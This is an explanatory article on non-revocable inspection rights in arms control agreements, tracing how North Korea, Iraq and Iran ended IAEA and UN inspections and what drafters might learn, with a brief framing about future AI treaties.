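# Non-revocable access in inspection and verification agreements

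## What does non-revocable inspection access mean?

Non-revocable access is a right to inspect that the inspected party cannot lawfully end by its own decision, even by leaving the agreement that created the right. The idea belongs to arms control, where states allow foreign or international inspectors to check that they are keeping a promise, such as a promise not to build nuclear weapons. Researchers have begun to ask what that experience means for agreements on artificial intelligence, among them Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, and Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* A developer might, for instance, let auditors follow a training run and then shut them out halfway. (A training run is the computation that produces or further trains an AI model. Engineers measure its size in FLOP,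 single arithmetic operations.)

Inspectors work on territory the inspected party controls. That party issues the visas, employs the guards and supplies the electricity for the cameras. Inspectors can therefore stay only while their host consents, or while expelling them would do it more harm than good. Losing them can also harm parties that have kept their word. As Baker points out, weak verification makes cheating safer and gives each party a reason to cheat before the others do.

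### The IAEA and its agreements

Most of the experience with this problem is nuclear. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses accounting, inspection and surveillance to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and a core group of about 275 inspectors regularly works on site.

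The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other members agree never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards.

A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the NPT must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The agreement follows the model text INFCIRC/153 and lasts only while the state is party to the NPT. An older type, the facility-specific agreement (the IAEA calls it "item-specific"), follows the model INFCIRC/66 and covers only named facilities, equipment or material. It does not lapse when a state leaves the NPT. The IAEA applies agreements of this type in India, Israel and Pakistan. An additional protocol supplements either type and gives inspectors more information and wider access,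 so they can look for undeclared activities. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had additional protocols.

### Notice, visits and data

Inspectors need three kinds of access: notice of what exists and what is about to change, visits to the sites, and disclosure of data.

A state must first declare its inventory so that inspectors have something to check. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the model texts. Under one of them, INFCIRC/153, a state declares all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and reports each later change of inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. The timing of a declaration can matter as much as its content.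 States once had to send preliminary design information on a new facility only 180 days before they brought nuclear material into it. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees safeguards, approved a stricter rule that requires a state to send the information as soon as it decides to build.

Inspectors also generally give the host notice before site visits. For routine inspections under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice at facilities that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and at least a week's notice at other facilities. It can make some of these inspections without notice. Where an additional protocol applies, inspectors already visiting a site can ask to see any other place on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases.

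Some arms control treaties also allow a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site at another party's request. Using that right depends on a government being willing to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have historically not used it when a great power backed the suspected violator.

A host with secrets to protect can ask for managed access, an inspection under agreed limits such as shrouding equipment or sampling records. Under the additional protocol, these limits must not prevent the IAEA from getting credible assurance that the location holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

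Data disclosure covers the accounts, operating records, measurements, samples and images that inspectors read, take away or receive remotely. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes the tools for collecting this evidence. To take an environmental sample, an inspector wipes a surface with very clean cloth. A laboratory then examines particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which can reveal past work with nuclear material. Cameras and seals gather evidence between visits. A passive seal is a single-use tag with a unique number and markings, while an active seal has a battery and a circuit that constantly monitors a loop of, for example, fibre-optic cable and logs every opening. If the state has agreed, some instruments send their data directly to IAEA headquarters in Vienna.

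Inspectors use seals and cameras to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the controlled items are. IAEA inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. Suppose inspectors measure the contents of a container, seal it and come back a year later. If the seal is intact, they can rely on the old measurement. If someone has opened the seal, or the camera stopped recording for a month, they can no longer rely on the old measurement and must measure again. If something is missing, they may never learn where it went. A short loss of access can therefore do harm that restoring access does not undo.

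### What the host still controls under a valid agreement

A state does not have to renounce anything to make an inspector's work harder. The model text of the comprehensive agreement, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' edition, leaves it several points of control:

- The IAEA needs the state's consent to each inspector it designates, and the state can object later to someone it has already accepted.
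- On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to "strategic points" that the two sides have specified beforehand, and to the records.
- If the state concludes that unusual circumstances require extended limits on access, the two sides must work out an arrangement around those limits.
- To see additional places or information in a special inspection, the IAEA must consult the state and obtain its agreement. A dispute goes to the Board or to arbitration.

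If a state keeps rejecting inspectors, however, the IAEA Board can take up the matter. When action is essential and urgent, the Board can call on the state to act without waiting for a dispute to be settled. The most useful rule is that the Board can report a state to the United Nations once it finds that the IAEA is *unable to verify* that no diversion has taken place, without having to show that the state diverted anything. Obstruction therefore carries a legal risk of its own, at least while the agreement lasts.

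### Five ways access ends

1. Expiry. The agreement reaches its end date. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear arms, ran out on 5 February 2026, as the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia (2026) noted that day, and the right to inspect under it ran out too.
2. Lawful withdrawal. A party uses the withdrawal clause, the article that lets it leave, usually after a notice period and with stated reasons. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, the only state ever to do so, though other parties have disputed whether its exit was valid.
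3. Suspension. A party stops performing some or all of its duties but remains a party. Russia did this with New START in February 2023: according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, it undertook to respect the treaty's central limits but stopped carrying out the verification provisions.
4. Refusal in breach. The duty is still in force and the party does not honour it. In 2025 Iran passed a law that set conditions on its cooperation with the IAEA while its comprehensive agreement still applied. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's Board described those conditions as "undue".
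5. The end of a voluntary arrangement. The host had allowed more than it was bound to allow, and stops. Iran had been applying an additional protocol provisionally, without having brought it into force, and suspended it in 2021, as Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) records.

The remedy depends on how access ends. Better drafting can deal with expiry, withdrawal and voluntary arrangements, because the host may have a right to end access in these cases and a stricter text would remove it. Suspension is harder to classify because its lawfulness depends on the treaty and on the grounds the party gives. Drafting does much less to prevent outright refusal, which the text already forbids. The defence against refusal has to come from its consequences for the host, or from information that continues to arrive despite it.

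Access can also stop without anyone revoking it, if both sides agree to a pause and one then declines to resume. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States and Russia made eighteen inspection visits a year under New START, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. They agreed to halt inspections during the pandemic, and NTI reports that Russia rebuffed the United States when it tried to restart them in the second half of 2022.

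A state may reject inspections while still accepting the limits they verify. In September 2025, the Kremlin offered to observe New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. This possibility is a reason to protect access separately from the limits.

### Legal, practical and physical irrevocability

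"Non-revocable" can mean that the host has no legal right to end access, that ending it would be futile or too expensive, or that the host is physically unable to end it. From here on, "non-revocable" alone has the legal meaning, and the other two are called "practically non-revocable" and "physically non-revocable".

Access is legally irrevocable when ending it is a breach under all circumstances, including after the party has left the agreement. Access under the comprehensive safeguards agreement does not meet this standard, because the inspectors' rights end when a state validly leaves the NPT. A survival clause, which keeps named duties in force after the agreement ends or a party leaves, would change that. Drafters have to write it in, since under general treaty law a departing party owes no further performance unless the treaty provides otherwise. A state that left and ended access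 would then be clearly violating an obligation, rather than using its right to leave, and other states could respond to the violation.

Access is irrevocable in practice if the host cannot stop the other side from getting the information it needs. One way to achieve this is to collect the information without the host's cooperation. Baker describes how the parties to some American–Soviet treaties relied on satellites, and presumably spies, without any inspectors. For nuclear tests, a worldwide network of sensor stations detects the acoustic waves and airborne particles that an explosion produces. If a state closed the stations on its own soil, those abroad could still detect its tests. The network already provides this information, although there is not yet a right to inspect suspicious events on site, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would authorise such inspections,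 is not in force.

Even this kind of monitoring requires some restraint from the monitored party. Andersson Sundén and colleagues surveyed 33 treaties, and several of the bilateral ones contain promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar means (ten clauses) or not to conceal things from them (seven clauses). Negotiators probably included these promises because a roof or a jammer could hinder monitoring.

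Remote monitoring from inside the host's facilities is a weaker form of non-revocable access. The host can cut the connection, but it cannot recall data that have already reached the IAEA in Vienna. Many instruments also regularly transmit data on their own condition, which the IAEA uses to detect failure or tampering early. If the host cuts such a feed, the inspectorate loses its view of the site but finds out quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that standing international inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other.

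The other way to make access practically irrevocable is to penalize the host for ending it. Under a snapback rule, sanctions return automatically unless states decide to keep them lifted. In escrow, a party hands data, keys or assets to a third party, which releases them only when agreed conditions are met. The host can still shut inspectors out under either arrangement, so how well they work depends on how much the host wants to avoid the penalty.

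Physical irrevocability would mean that the host could not remove the inspectors or disable their instruments even if it were ready to accept every penalty. Hardly any regime has achieved this. The closest to a permanent presence may be Votkinsk in Russia, where thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory for thirteen years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and watched every truck that left the gate. Moscow could have expelled them at any time, but it would presumably have lost its own inspectors outside a plant in Utah, so reciprocity protected the Americans. The IAEA had no such leverage in North Korea, and when the government ordered its inspectors out in April 2009, they were gone within days. Equipment is no harder to remove than people. A seal shows that someone has opened a container but does not prevent it, and a camera runs only as long as the host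 leaves it alone.

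## How did North Korea remove its inspectors in 2002 and 2009?

North Korea has expelled IAEA inspectors twice, and both times they left within four days of being ordered out. In December 2002 the country was still a party to the NPT, so the expulsion broke a safeguards agreement that was in force. In April 2009 the inspectors were working under a much narrower arrangement, which covered five closed installations and depended on North Korea's invitation.

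### The 1992 agreement and the refused sites

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty allows 18 months to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement (Mutalov 2025, *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation*), but North Korea's took effect only on 10 April 1992. Before then, the IAEA inspected two research facilities under a facility-specific 1977 agreement. According to the IAEA Director General's 2011 history of the case, *Aplicación de salvaguardias en la República Popular Democrática de Corea*, the new agreement suspended the old one for as long as the new one remained in force.

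In May 1992 North Korea declared its nuclear material and inspections began. The inspectors examined plutonium that North Korea said it had separated from spent reactor fuel, and the waste left over from the separation. Both should have come from the same fuel and processing, but they did not match, and the analysis indicated that North Korea had recovered more plutonium than it had declared. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA Director General asked for a special inspection of two sites where the agency believed there was more waste. North Korea replied that the sites were military and non-nuclear, and kept the inspectors out.

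On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA's Director General replied the same day that the safeguards agreement would stay in force until the withdrawal took effect. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. In May the Council "called upon" North Korea to reconsider, wording that Mutalov reads as creating no legal duty. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea suspended the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

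For the next year North Korea let inspectors maintain their cameras and seals but do little else. In December 1993, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the Director General told the Board that such limited work no longer gave any meaningful assurance. In May 1994, North Korea began unloading the fuel from its 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. The inspectors wanted to know whether this was the reactor's first load of fuel, as North Korea claimed. If it was not, an earlier load might have supplied undeclared plutonium. Although the inspectors were still in the country, North Korea unloaded the fuel in a way that prevented the necessary checks, and the IAEA has never been able to verify the 1992 declaration.

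### The freeze and the first expulsion

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which the United States would arrange for two new power reactors of a type less suited to weapons work, and North Korea would freeze its existing reactors and the plants that served them. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously to monitor five frozen facilities, and still applied ordinary safeguards at four others.

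The IAEA and North Korea never agreed on why the inspectors were there. The IAEA considered monitoring the freeze part of its work under the safeguards agreement. North Korea claimed a special position in which it no longer had to allow inspections under that agreement. It refused sampling and some measurements at the frozen plants, and it sent no accounts of the nuclear material. The Agreed Framework allowed much of this because it deferred full compliance with safeguards until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, as NTI notes. In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to verify the 1992 declaration. North Korea would not discuss a verification programme, despite 17 rounds of technical talks.

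The Framework broke down in late 2002. In October the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a uranium enrichment programme, and in November the consortium building the new reactors suspended deliveries of heavy fuel oil. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), which the Director General sent to the Board on 30 December, describes what followed almost day by day.

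On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze. It asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would otherwise act alone. The Director General replied that this would breach the safeguards agreement and proposed a meeting on how to move from monitoring the freeze to full safeguards. North Korea answered on 14 December that the freeze rested on its agreement with the United States and on no accord with the IAEA, so there was nothing to discuss. A week later its staff began to disable the equipment:

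- 21 December: most of the seals, and the surveillance equipment, at the 5-megawatt reactor.
- 22 December: all the seals and cameras at the reactor's storage pond, which held more than 8,000 spent fuel rods containing a significant amount of plutonium.
- 23 December: seals on equipment and large quantities of nuclear scrap at the fuel fabrication plant.
- 23 and 24 December: seals and cameras at the reprocessing plant, where workers could separate plutonium from the spent fuel.

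On 27 December North Korea wrote that the inspectors' mission had "automatically come to its end" when the freeze ended. The Director General insisted that the safeguards agreement required them to stay, especially while North Korea reloaded the reactor and ran the reprocessing plant. Officials told the inspectors that North Korea would not reply. The last two inspectors left on 31 December.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003, ten days after the inspectors had gone. *NPT Withdrawal*, by Bunn and Rhinelander, puts the two events in the opposite order, but the IAEA's report, written before the withdrawal, already describes the expulsion. The order matters because it means North Korea ended inspections in breach of an agreement it had not yet claimed to have left, rather than by using the treaty's withdrawal provision.

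### Was the 2003 withdrawal valid?

Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give all other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events. North Korea announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003 and said it would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served 89 days of notice in 1993, before suspending its withdrawal, and that only one day remained.

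Bunn and Timerbaev, two diplomats who had negotiated the NPT, made the most detailed case against the withdrawal in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005). They doubted that a country could complete a ten-year-old notice with a single day. Mutalov reports that most legal experts also rejected this way of counting the notice period. But the passage of time may have fixed the defect. Bunn and Timerbaev acknowledge that far more than the required three months had passed by the time they wrote, and they turn to North Korea's reasons for withdrawing.

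North Korea's 1993 notice gave two reasons for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the alleged partiality of the IAEA's inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev found neither adequate. Such exercises had taken place many times, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They did not think the complaint about inspectors, even if true, concerned the treaty's subject matter. In 2003 North Korea added that the United States was targeting it for a pre-emptive strike, which sounds more like a threat to supreme interests. But North Korea could not easily use that reason because it was relying on the 1993 notice, which did not include it.

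North Korea's best argument rests on the word "decides", which seems to leave the judgement to the departing state. The United States described withdrawal as a sovereign right at the NPT's 2005 review conference. Bunn and Timerbaev answer this argument with the drafting history. The negotiators took most of the clause from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground, then added the notice to the Security Council and the statement of reasons. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, Brazil objected that these additions restricted the right to leave, and the Soviet negotiator agreed that they did, but the text stayed the same. This history is good evidence that the drafters wanted the Council to review withdrawals, but weaker evidence that a withdrawal with poor reasons has no legal effect if the Council does nothing.

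China opposed any Security Council order to North Korea in 1993 and again in 2003, and in April 2003 the Council only expressed concern. The NPT's parties have never issued an agreed statement on whether North Korea is still a party, and the IAEA, which is not a party itself, says that it cannot determine who belongs to the treaty. In January 2003 an IAEA spokesman treated the safeguards agreement as in force for the rest of the three-month notice period, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. The Director General later told the Board that the comprehensive agreement applied if North Korea was still a party, and that the 1977 agreement on research facilities should apply instead if it had left. By June 2008 he had received no guidance from the parties.

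After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1718 under the chapter of the UN Charter that allows binding measures. The resolution required North Korea to act strictly in accordance with the duties of NPT parties and the terms of its safeguards agreement, and to give the IAEA any further access to people, documents, equipment and facilities that the agency considered necessary. Mutalov concludes that the resolution legally reinstated all the provisions of the safeguards regime. On that reading, North Korea has had to accept full inspections since 2006, whether or not it validly left the NPT.

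### The inspectors' return in 2007

The inspectors returned under a deal that China, Japan, Russia, the United States and the two Koreas reached in the Six-Party Talks on 13 February 2007. North Korea agreed to shut and seal Yongbyon and invite the IAEA to monitor it. The NZ Herald reported that North Korea would receive another 950,000 tonnes of fuel oil, or equivalent aid, for closing the site and taking steps to disable all its nuclear facilities.

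An IAEA team negotiated an "ad hoc arrangement" in Pyongyang in late June, and the Board authorised it on 9 July. The inspectors still needed an invitation from North Korea before they could go, as Director General Mohamed ElBaradei explained in *UN nuclear inspectors to revisit DPR Korea*. They arrived on 14 July and confirmed three days later that five installations had shut down, four at Yongbyon and one at Taechon. The agency had not budgeted for the mission, so ElBaradei asked member states for €1.7 million for 2007 and €2.2 million for 2008 in the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*.

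The arrangement gave inspectors access to everything that North Korea had shut down or sealed, according to the agency's text as quoted in The Irish Times' *N Korea to allow shutdown monitoring*. North Korea also agreed to tell the IAEA before changing the design or status of a site, so that inspectors could judge the effect, the Mail & Guardian reported. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007) reports that inspectors installed seals, cameras and radiation monitors, and could visit any location at the fuel plant, the reprocessing plant and the 5-megawatt reactor. Within a month they found that the reprocessing plant had changed since 2002 and now had equipment for turning plutonium into metal.

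The inspectors could confirm that a reactor was off and a seal intact, but they could not determine how much plutonium existed or whether any had gone elsewhere. According to the IAEA's 2011 history, the arrangement did not include accounting for nuclear material or verifying it.

| | Safeguards agreement, from 1992 | Freeze monitoring, 1994–2002 | Ad hoc arrangement, 2007–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
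| What inspectors checked | That no nuclear material went to weapons | That five facilities stayed frozen | That five installations stayed shut |
| Material covered | All material in peaceful activities | Material at the frozen facilities, under seal | Some material, under seals and monitors |
| Accounts of material | Required | North Korea sent none | Not included |
| When access ended | With NPT membership | With the freeze, in North Korea's view | With the shutdown, in North Korea's view |

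### The second expulsion

North Korea first withdrew this access in the autumn of 2008. The IAEA's *Aplicación de salvaguardias en la República Popular Democrática de Corea (RPDC)* (2009) reports that inspectors removed their seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant by 24 September, at North Korea's request, and then lost access to the building. On 9 October North Korea barred them from all the facilities, saying it was preparing to restart them, so there was no shutdown left to monitor. It let the inspectors back in four days later.

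The final break followed a rocket launch on 5 April 2009, which North Korea described as putting a satellite into orbit. On 13 April the Security Council issued a presidential statement, which is less formal than a resolution. According to UN News' *UN nuclear inspectors leave DPR Korea*, the Council said the launch violated Resolution 1718, demanded no more launches, and promised to adjust sanctions by the end of the month.

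On 14 April 2009, North Korea told the inspectors at Yongbyon that it was ending all cooperation with the IAEA. It told them to remove their equipment, after which they would have no access, and to leave the country as soon as possible. It also said it would restart all its facilities and reprocess its spent fuel (IAEA, 2009). On 15 April the inspectors removed every seal and switched off the cameras. They left the country on 16 April (IAEA, 2009).

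In 2002 the IAEA refused to remove its seals, and North Korean staff cut them. In 2009 the inspectors removed the seals, probably because their legal footing was weaker than in 2002. The Director General had cited the safeguards agreement throughout December 2002, whereas in August 2009 he reported that the agency had ended the arrangement at North Korea's request and had applied no safeguards in the country since December 2002.

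It is largely true that, for the inspectors' day-to-day work, North Korea had little binding access left to revoke. The inspectors had come by invitation, with outside funding, to monitor plants that North Korea had agreed to close in return for aid. When North Korea decided to reopen the plants, the IAEA did not invoke a right to stay.

But North Korea was obliged to give inspectors far more access than they were using. Resolution 1718 had imposed the terms of the safeguards agreement and additional requirements. The 1992 agreement still applied if the withdrawal was invalid, and if it was valid, the 1977 agreement should have covered the two research facilities. However, inspectors had no working procedures under any of these instruments for checking accounts and taking samples. The expulsion ended a voluntary arrangement and left North Korea in breach of a binding resolution that it had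 never carried out.

### What followed, and what outsiders can see

The first expulsion freed more plutonium from monitoring than the second. With the seals gone from the 8,000 spent fuel rods, the IAEA could no longer verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material, and over the next two years Pyongyang repeatedly claimed to be making weapons from the plutonium. In March 2009, the fuel rods unloaded from the reactor during the second monitoring period were still under seals and cameras, but six weeks later nobody outside North Korea was monitoring them.

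North Korea tested a second nuclear device on 25 May 2009, 39 days after the inspectors left. It had tested its first in 2006, before the monitoring began, so the loss of access did not give it the ability to build a bomb. On 12 June the Security Council adopted Resolution 1874, which demanded an early return to the NPT and to safeguards. The resolution also authorised inspections of suspect ships and restricted financial services. The *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011) concluded that sanctions had clearly not stopped the nuclear programme.

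In February 2012 North Korea offered to let the IAEA monitor a pause in uranium enrichment at Yongbyon, but only while productive talks with the United States continued (IAEA, 2012). The inspectors have not returned, and the agency now relies largely on satellite images and information North Korea publishes.

These sources show construction well. In August 2025 the IAEA reported a new building at Yongbyon that resembled the enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. According to the Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*, the agency had worked out that builders started in December 2024 and finished the exterior in May. By March 2026, according to India Strategic, Director General Rafael Grossi could describe the building's power supply and cooling and tell the Board that fitting-out might be under way inside.

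The IAEA saw the building's interior only when North Korea chose to show it. State media published photographs of Kim Jong Un's visit in June 2026, and the agency matched them to its satellite images (ExchangeMonitor, 2026). In its report of 28 August 2026, the agency identified the building as a second uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with centrifuges on both floors and room for up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges). It also found signs that an annex at Kangson, built in 2024, had been operating since January, according to The Star's *New nuclear facilities emerge* (2026).

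Quantities are much harder to judge from outside. Grossi expected a significant rise in enrichment capacity, but said in April 2026 that production was "not easy to calculate" without visiting the site, according to Dawn's *North Korea boosting ability to make nuclear arms*. On the same trip, he estimated North Korea's arsenal at "a few dozen warheads", as Daily Sabah's *North Korea expanding ability to build nuclear weapons* reported. Safeguards inspectors are supposed to account for nuclear material far more precisely.

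### Lessons for drafting

Drafters can correct some of the weaknesses in the texts that North Korea exploited. A withdrawal notice should lapse when a party suspends it, so that leaving later requires a new notice and the full waiting period. North Korea suspended its notice with one day left and resumed it almost ten years later, which left the Security Council a single day to respond. Someone also needs the authority to rule on whether a party has left. Without a ruling, the IAEA could not be certain which of two agreements to apply.

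Inspectors' access should not depend on the bargain that brought them in. In 2002 and again in 2008, North Korea argued that its decision to restart the plants had ended the inspectors' task. An agreement could instead require that inspectors stay and see more when a frozen activity resumes, because their information is most valuable then. It could also require them to collect irreplaceable evidence, such as a reactor's operating history, before a dispute begins. Finally, it could attach consequences to the first refusal of access to a site, since North Korea had for almost ten years denied the IAEA access it needed before it expelled anyone.

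After 2003, several governments and experts proposed keeping safeguards in force for states that leave the NPT. North Korea's record gives little reason to think such a rule would have kept inspectors at Yongbyon. The safeguards agreement already prohibited the 2002 expulsion, and Resolution 1718 already required the access that North Korea ended in 2009. The North Korean government tolerated a finding of non-compliance, the loss of technical assistance and fuel oil, and eventually heavy sanctions. A government with more trade to lose, or more concern for its legal standing, might behave differently.

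The case also does not prove that penalties are useless, because the severe ones came late. The Security Council imposed no sanctions when the inspectors left in 2002 or when North Korea announced its withdrawal. It imposed them in October 2006, after the inspectors had been gone for almost four years and North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. North Korea did respond to incentives for a time, trading access for fuel in 2007.

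## How have Iraq, Iran and Russia ended inspections without leaving their agreements?

Iraq, Iran and Russia shut inspectors out while still bound by the agreement or resolution that had let them in. North Korea began the same way in 2002 but announced its withdrawal from the NPT ten days after the inspectors left. Iraq never withdrew from any agreement, Russia let its treaty expire, and Iran was still in the NPT in early December 2026. The UN Security Council had imposed Iraq's obligations after a military defeat. Iran had accepted inspections by treaty and voluntarily added more. Russia had agreed to inspections as an equal of the United States, which opened its own bases in return.

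### Iraq: access imposed by the Security Council

In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and any material it could use for nuclear weapons. The Council created a UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and assigned the nuclear inspections to the IAEA. Few inspectors have had stronger legal rights, because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind states, and the resolution had no withdrawal clause. An embargo on Iraqi oil was to last until Iraq had disarmed.

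Iraq began to obstruct the inspectors within weeks. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks that were carrying away uranium enrichment equipment. The UN Security Council responded in August with Resolution 707, which demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any place, record or vehicle the inspectors wanted to see, and the right to fly over the whole country. In September Iraqi troops held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team would not hand back documents about the nuclear weapons programme. In October, in Resolution 715, the Council approved plans for monitoring that would continue after Iraq had disarmed. Iraq did not accept those plans until November 1993.

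UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme that it had hidden from inspectors for four years. But the UN had to renegotiate access that the Security Council had already ordered. In 1996 UNSCOM agreed to limit the number of inspectors who entered sites Iraq called sensitive. In February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan signed a memorandum in Baghdad under which diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites.

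Iraq also tried to choose who inspected it. In October 1997 it ordered UNSCOM's American members to leave, and it expelled them in November. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, withdrew nearly all his other inspectors rather than let Iraq select them by nationality. The inspectors, including the Americans, returned about a week later, after Russia mediated. In January 1998 Iraq blocked a team because it considered the team's American leader, Scott Ritter, a spy.

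Cooperation ended in stages. On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped inspections of new sites but let UNSCOM go on monitoring the known ones. On 31 October it stopped the monitoring too. It reversed both decisions on 14 November, with American bombers already on their way, and inspections resumed for a month. On 15 December Butler reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The UN withdrew the inspectors the next day, on American advice, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. Many later accounts wrongly say that Iraq expelled them. After the strikes, Iraq refused to let them back.

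Iraq's refusal lasted almost four years. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, and offered to suspend sanctions in return for cooperation, but Iraq rejected the offer. From 2000 the IAEA did make a short visit each year to check declared uranium at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre, but it could not learn from these visits what was happening anywhere else. It made them under Iraq's ordinary safeguards agreement, which Iraq continued to honour while it defied the Council's much stronger resolutions.

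Iraq offered to readmit inspectors in September 2002, when the United States was openly preparing to invade. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. The resolution overrode the special rules for presidential sites and allowed inspectors to interview Iraqis in private or abroad. Inspections resumed on 27 November. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before the UN withdrew its staff on 18 March 2003, two days before the invasion began.

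The four-year gap harmed Iraq as well as the inspectors. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Continuous monitoring might have made the mistake harder to sustain. But it might not have prevented the war, since the United States invaded even though inspectors had been visiting suspect sites and finding no stockpiles.

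### Iran: access removed piece by piece

Iran began by ending access that it was largely free to end. In a 2015 deal with six powers, it accepted more inspection than its comprehensive safeguards agreement required, in exchange for sanctions relief. It provisionally applied an additional protocol and let the IAEA put cameras in the workshops that made centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In December 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law to end the extra access unless the sanctions were lifted.

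On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional protocol, which was voluntary. On the same day it broke a binding commitment by no longer following the IAEA's rule on early design information for new facilities. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), Iran had accepted the rule in 2003 and can change it only by agreement with the agency.

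In February 2021, Iran and the IAEA agreed that the monitoring equipment would continue to record, but that Iran would keep the recordings and hand them over only if the sanctions ended. The arrangement resembled escrow, except that the inspected state held the deposit instead of a third party. The cameras stayed on for a time, but the sanctions did not end and the IAEA never got the recordings.

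In June 2022 the IAEA's Board criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 of the agency's cameras, but left about 40 others at sites where the comprehensive agreement required them. Director General Rafael Grossi warned that within three or four weeks the agency would no longer be able to piece together what had happened since the removal. In June 2026 the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) recorded that inspectors had not been inside the centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so the agency still could not say how many centrifuges Iran had.

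Iran then used its right to object to inspectors it had already accepted, rejecting several of the IAEA's most experienced in September 2023. Grossi said they made up about a third of the core group assigned to the country and included enrichment specialists. He acknowledged that the agreement allowed Iran to reject inspectors but called the scale "unprecedented". Iran had barred 38 inspectors in January 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions, and the IAEA said at the time that it had enough others.

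Barring individual inspectors is hard to counter because each objection is lawful and inspections continue, perhaps as often as before. But an inspector who has spent years in an enrichment hall is more likely to notice a changed pipe than a replacement on a first visit. Butler refused in 1997 to work with a team that Iraq had selected, but the IAEA carried on in Iran, probably because it would have lost its remaining inspections by pulling out.

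Iran usually reduced access soon after other states criticised it. It had the cameras removed in the same week as the Board's resolution of June 2022, and it withdrew the inspectors' accreditation days after a group of mostly Western governments called on it to cooperate. The Board's main power over a state that obstructs inspectors is to adopt a resolution, but Iran has tended to respond to resolutions by reducing access further.

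### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that no state can suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

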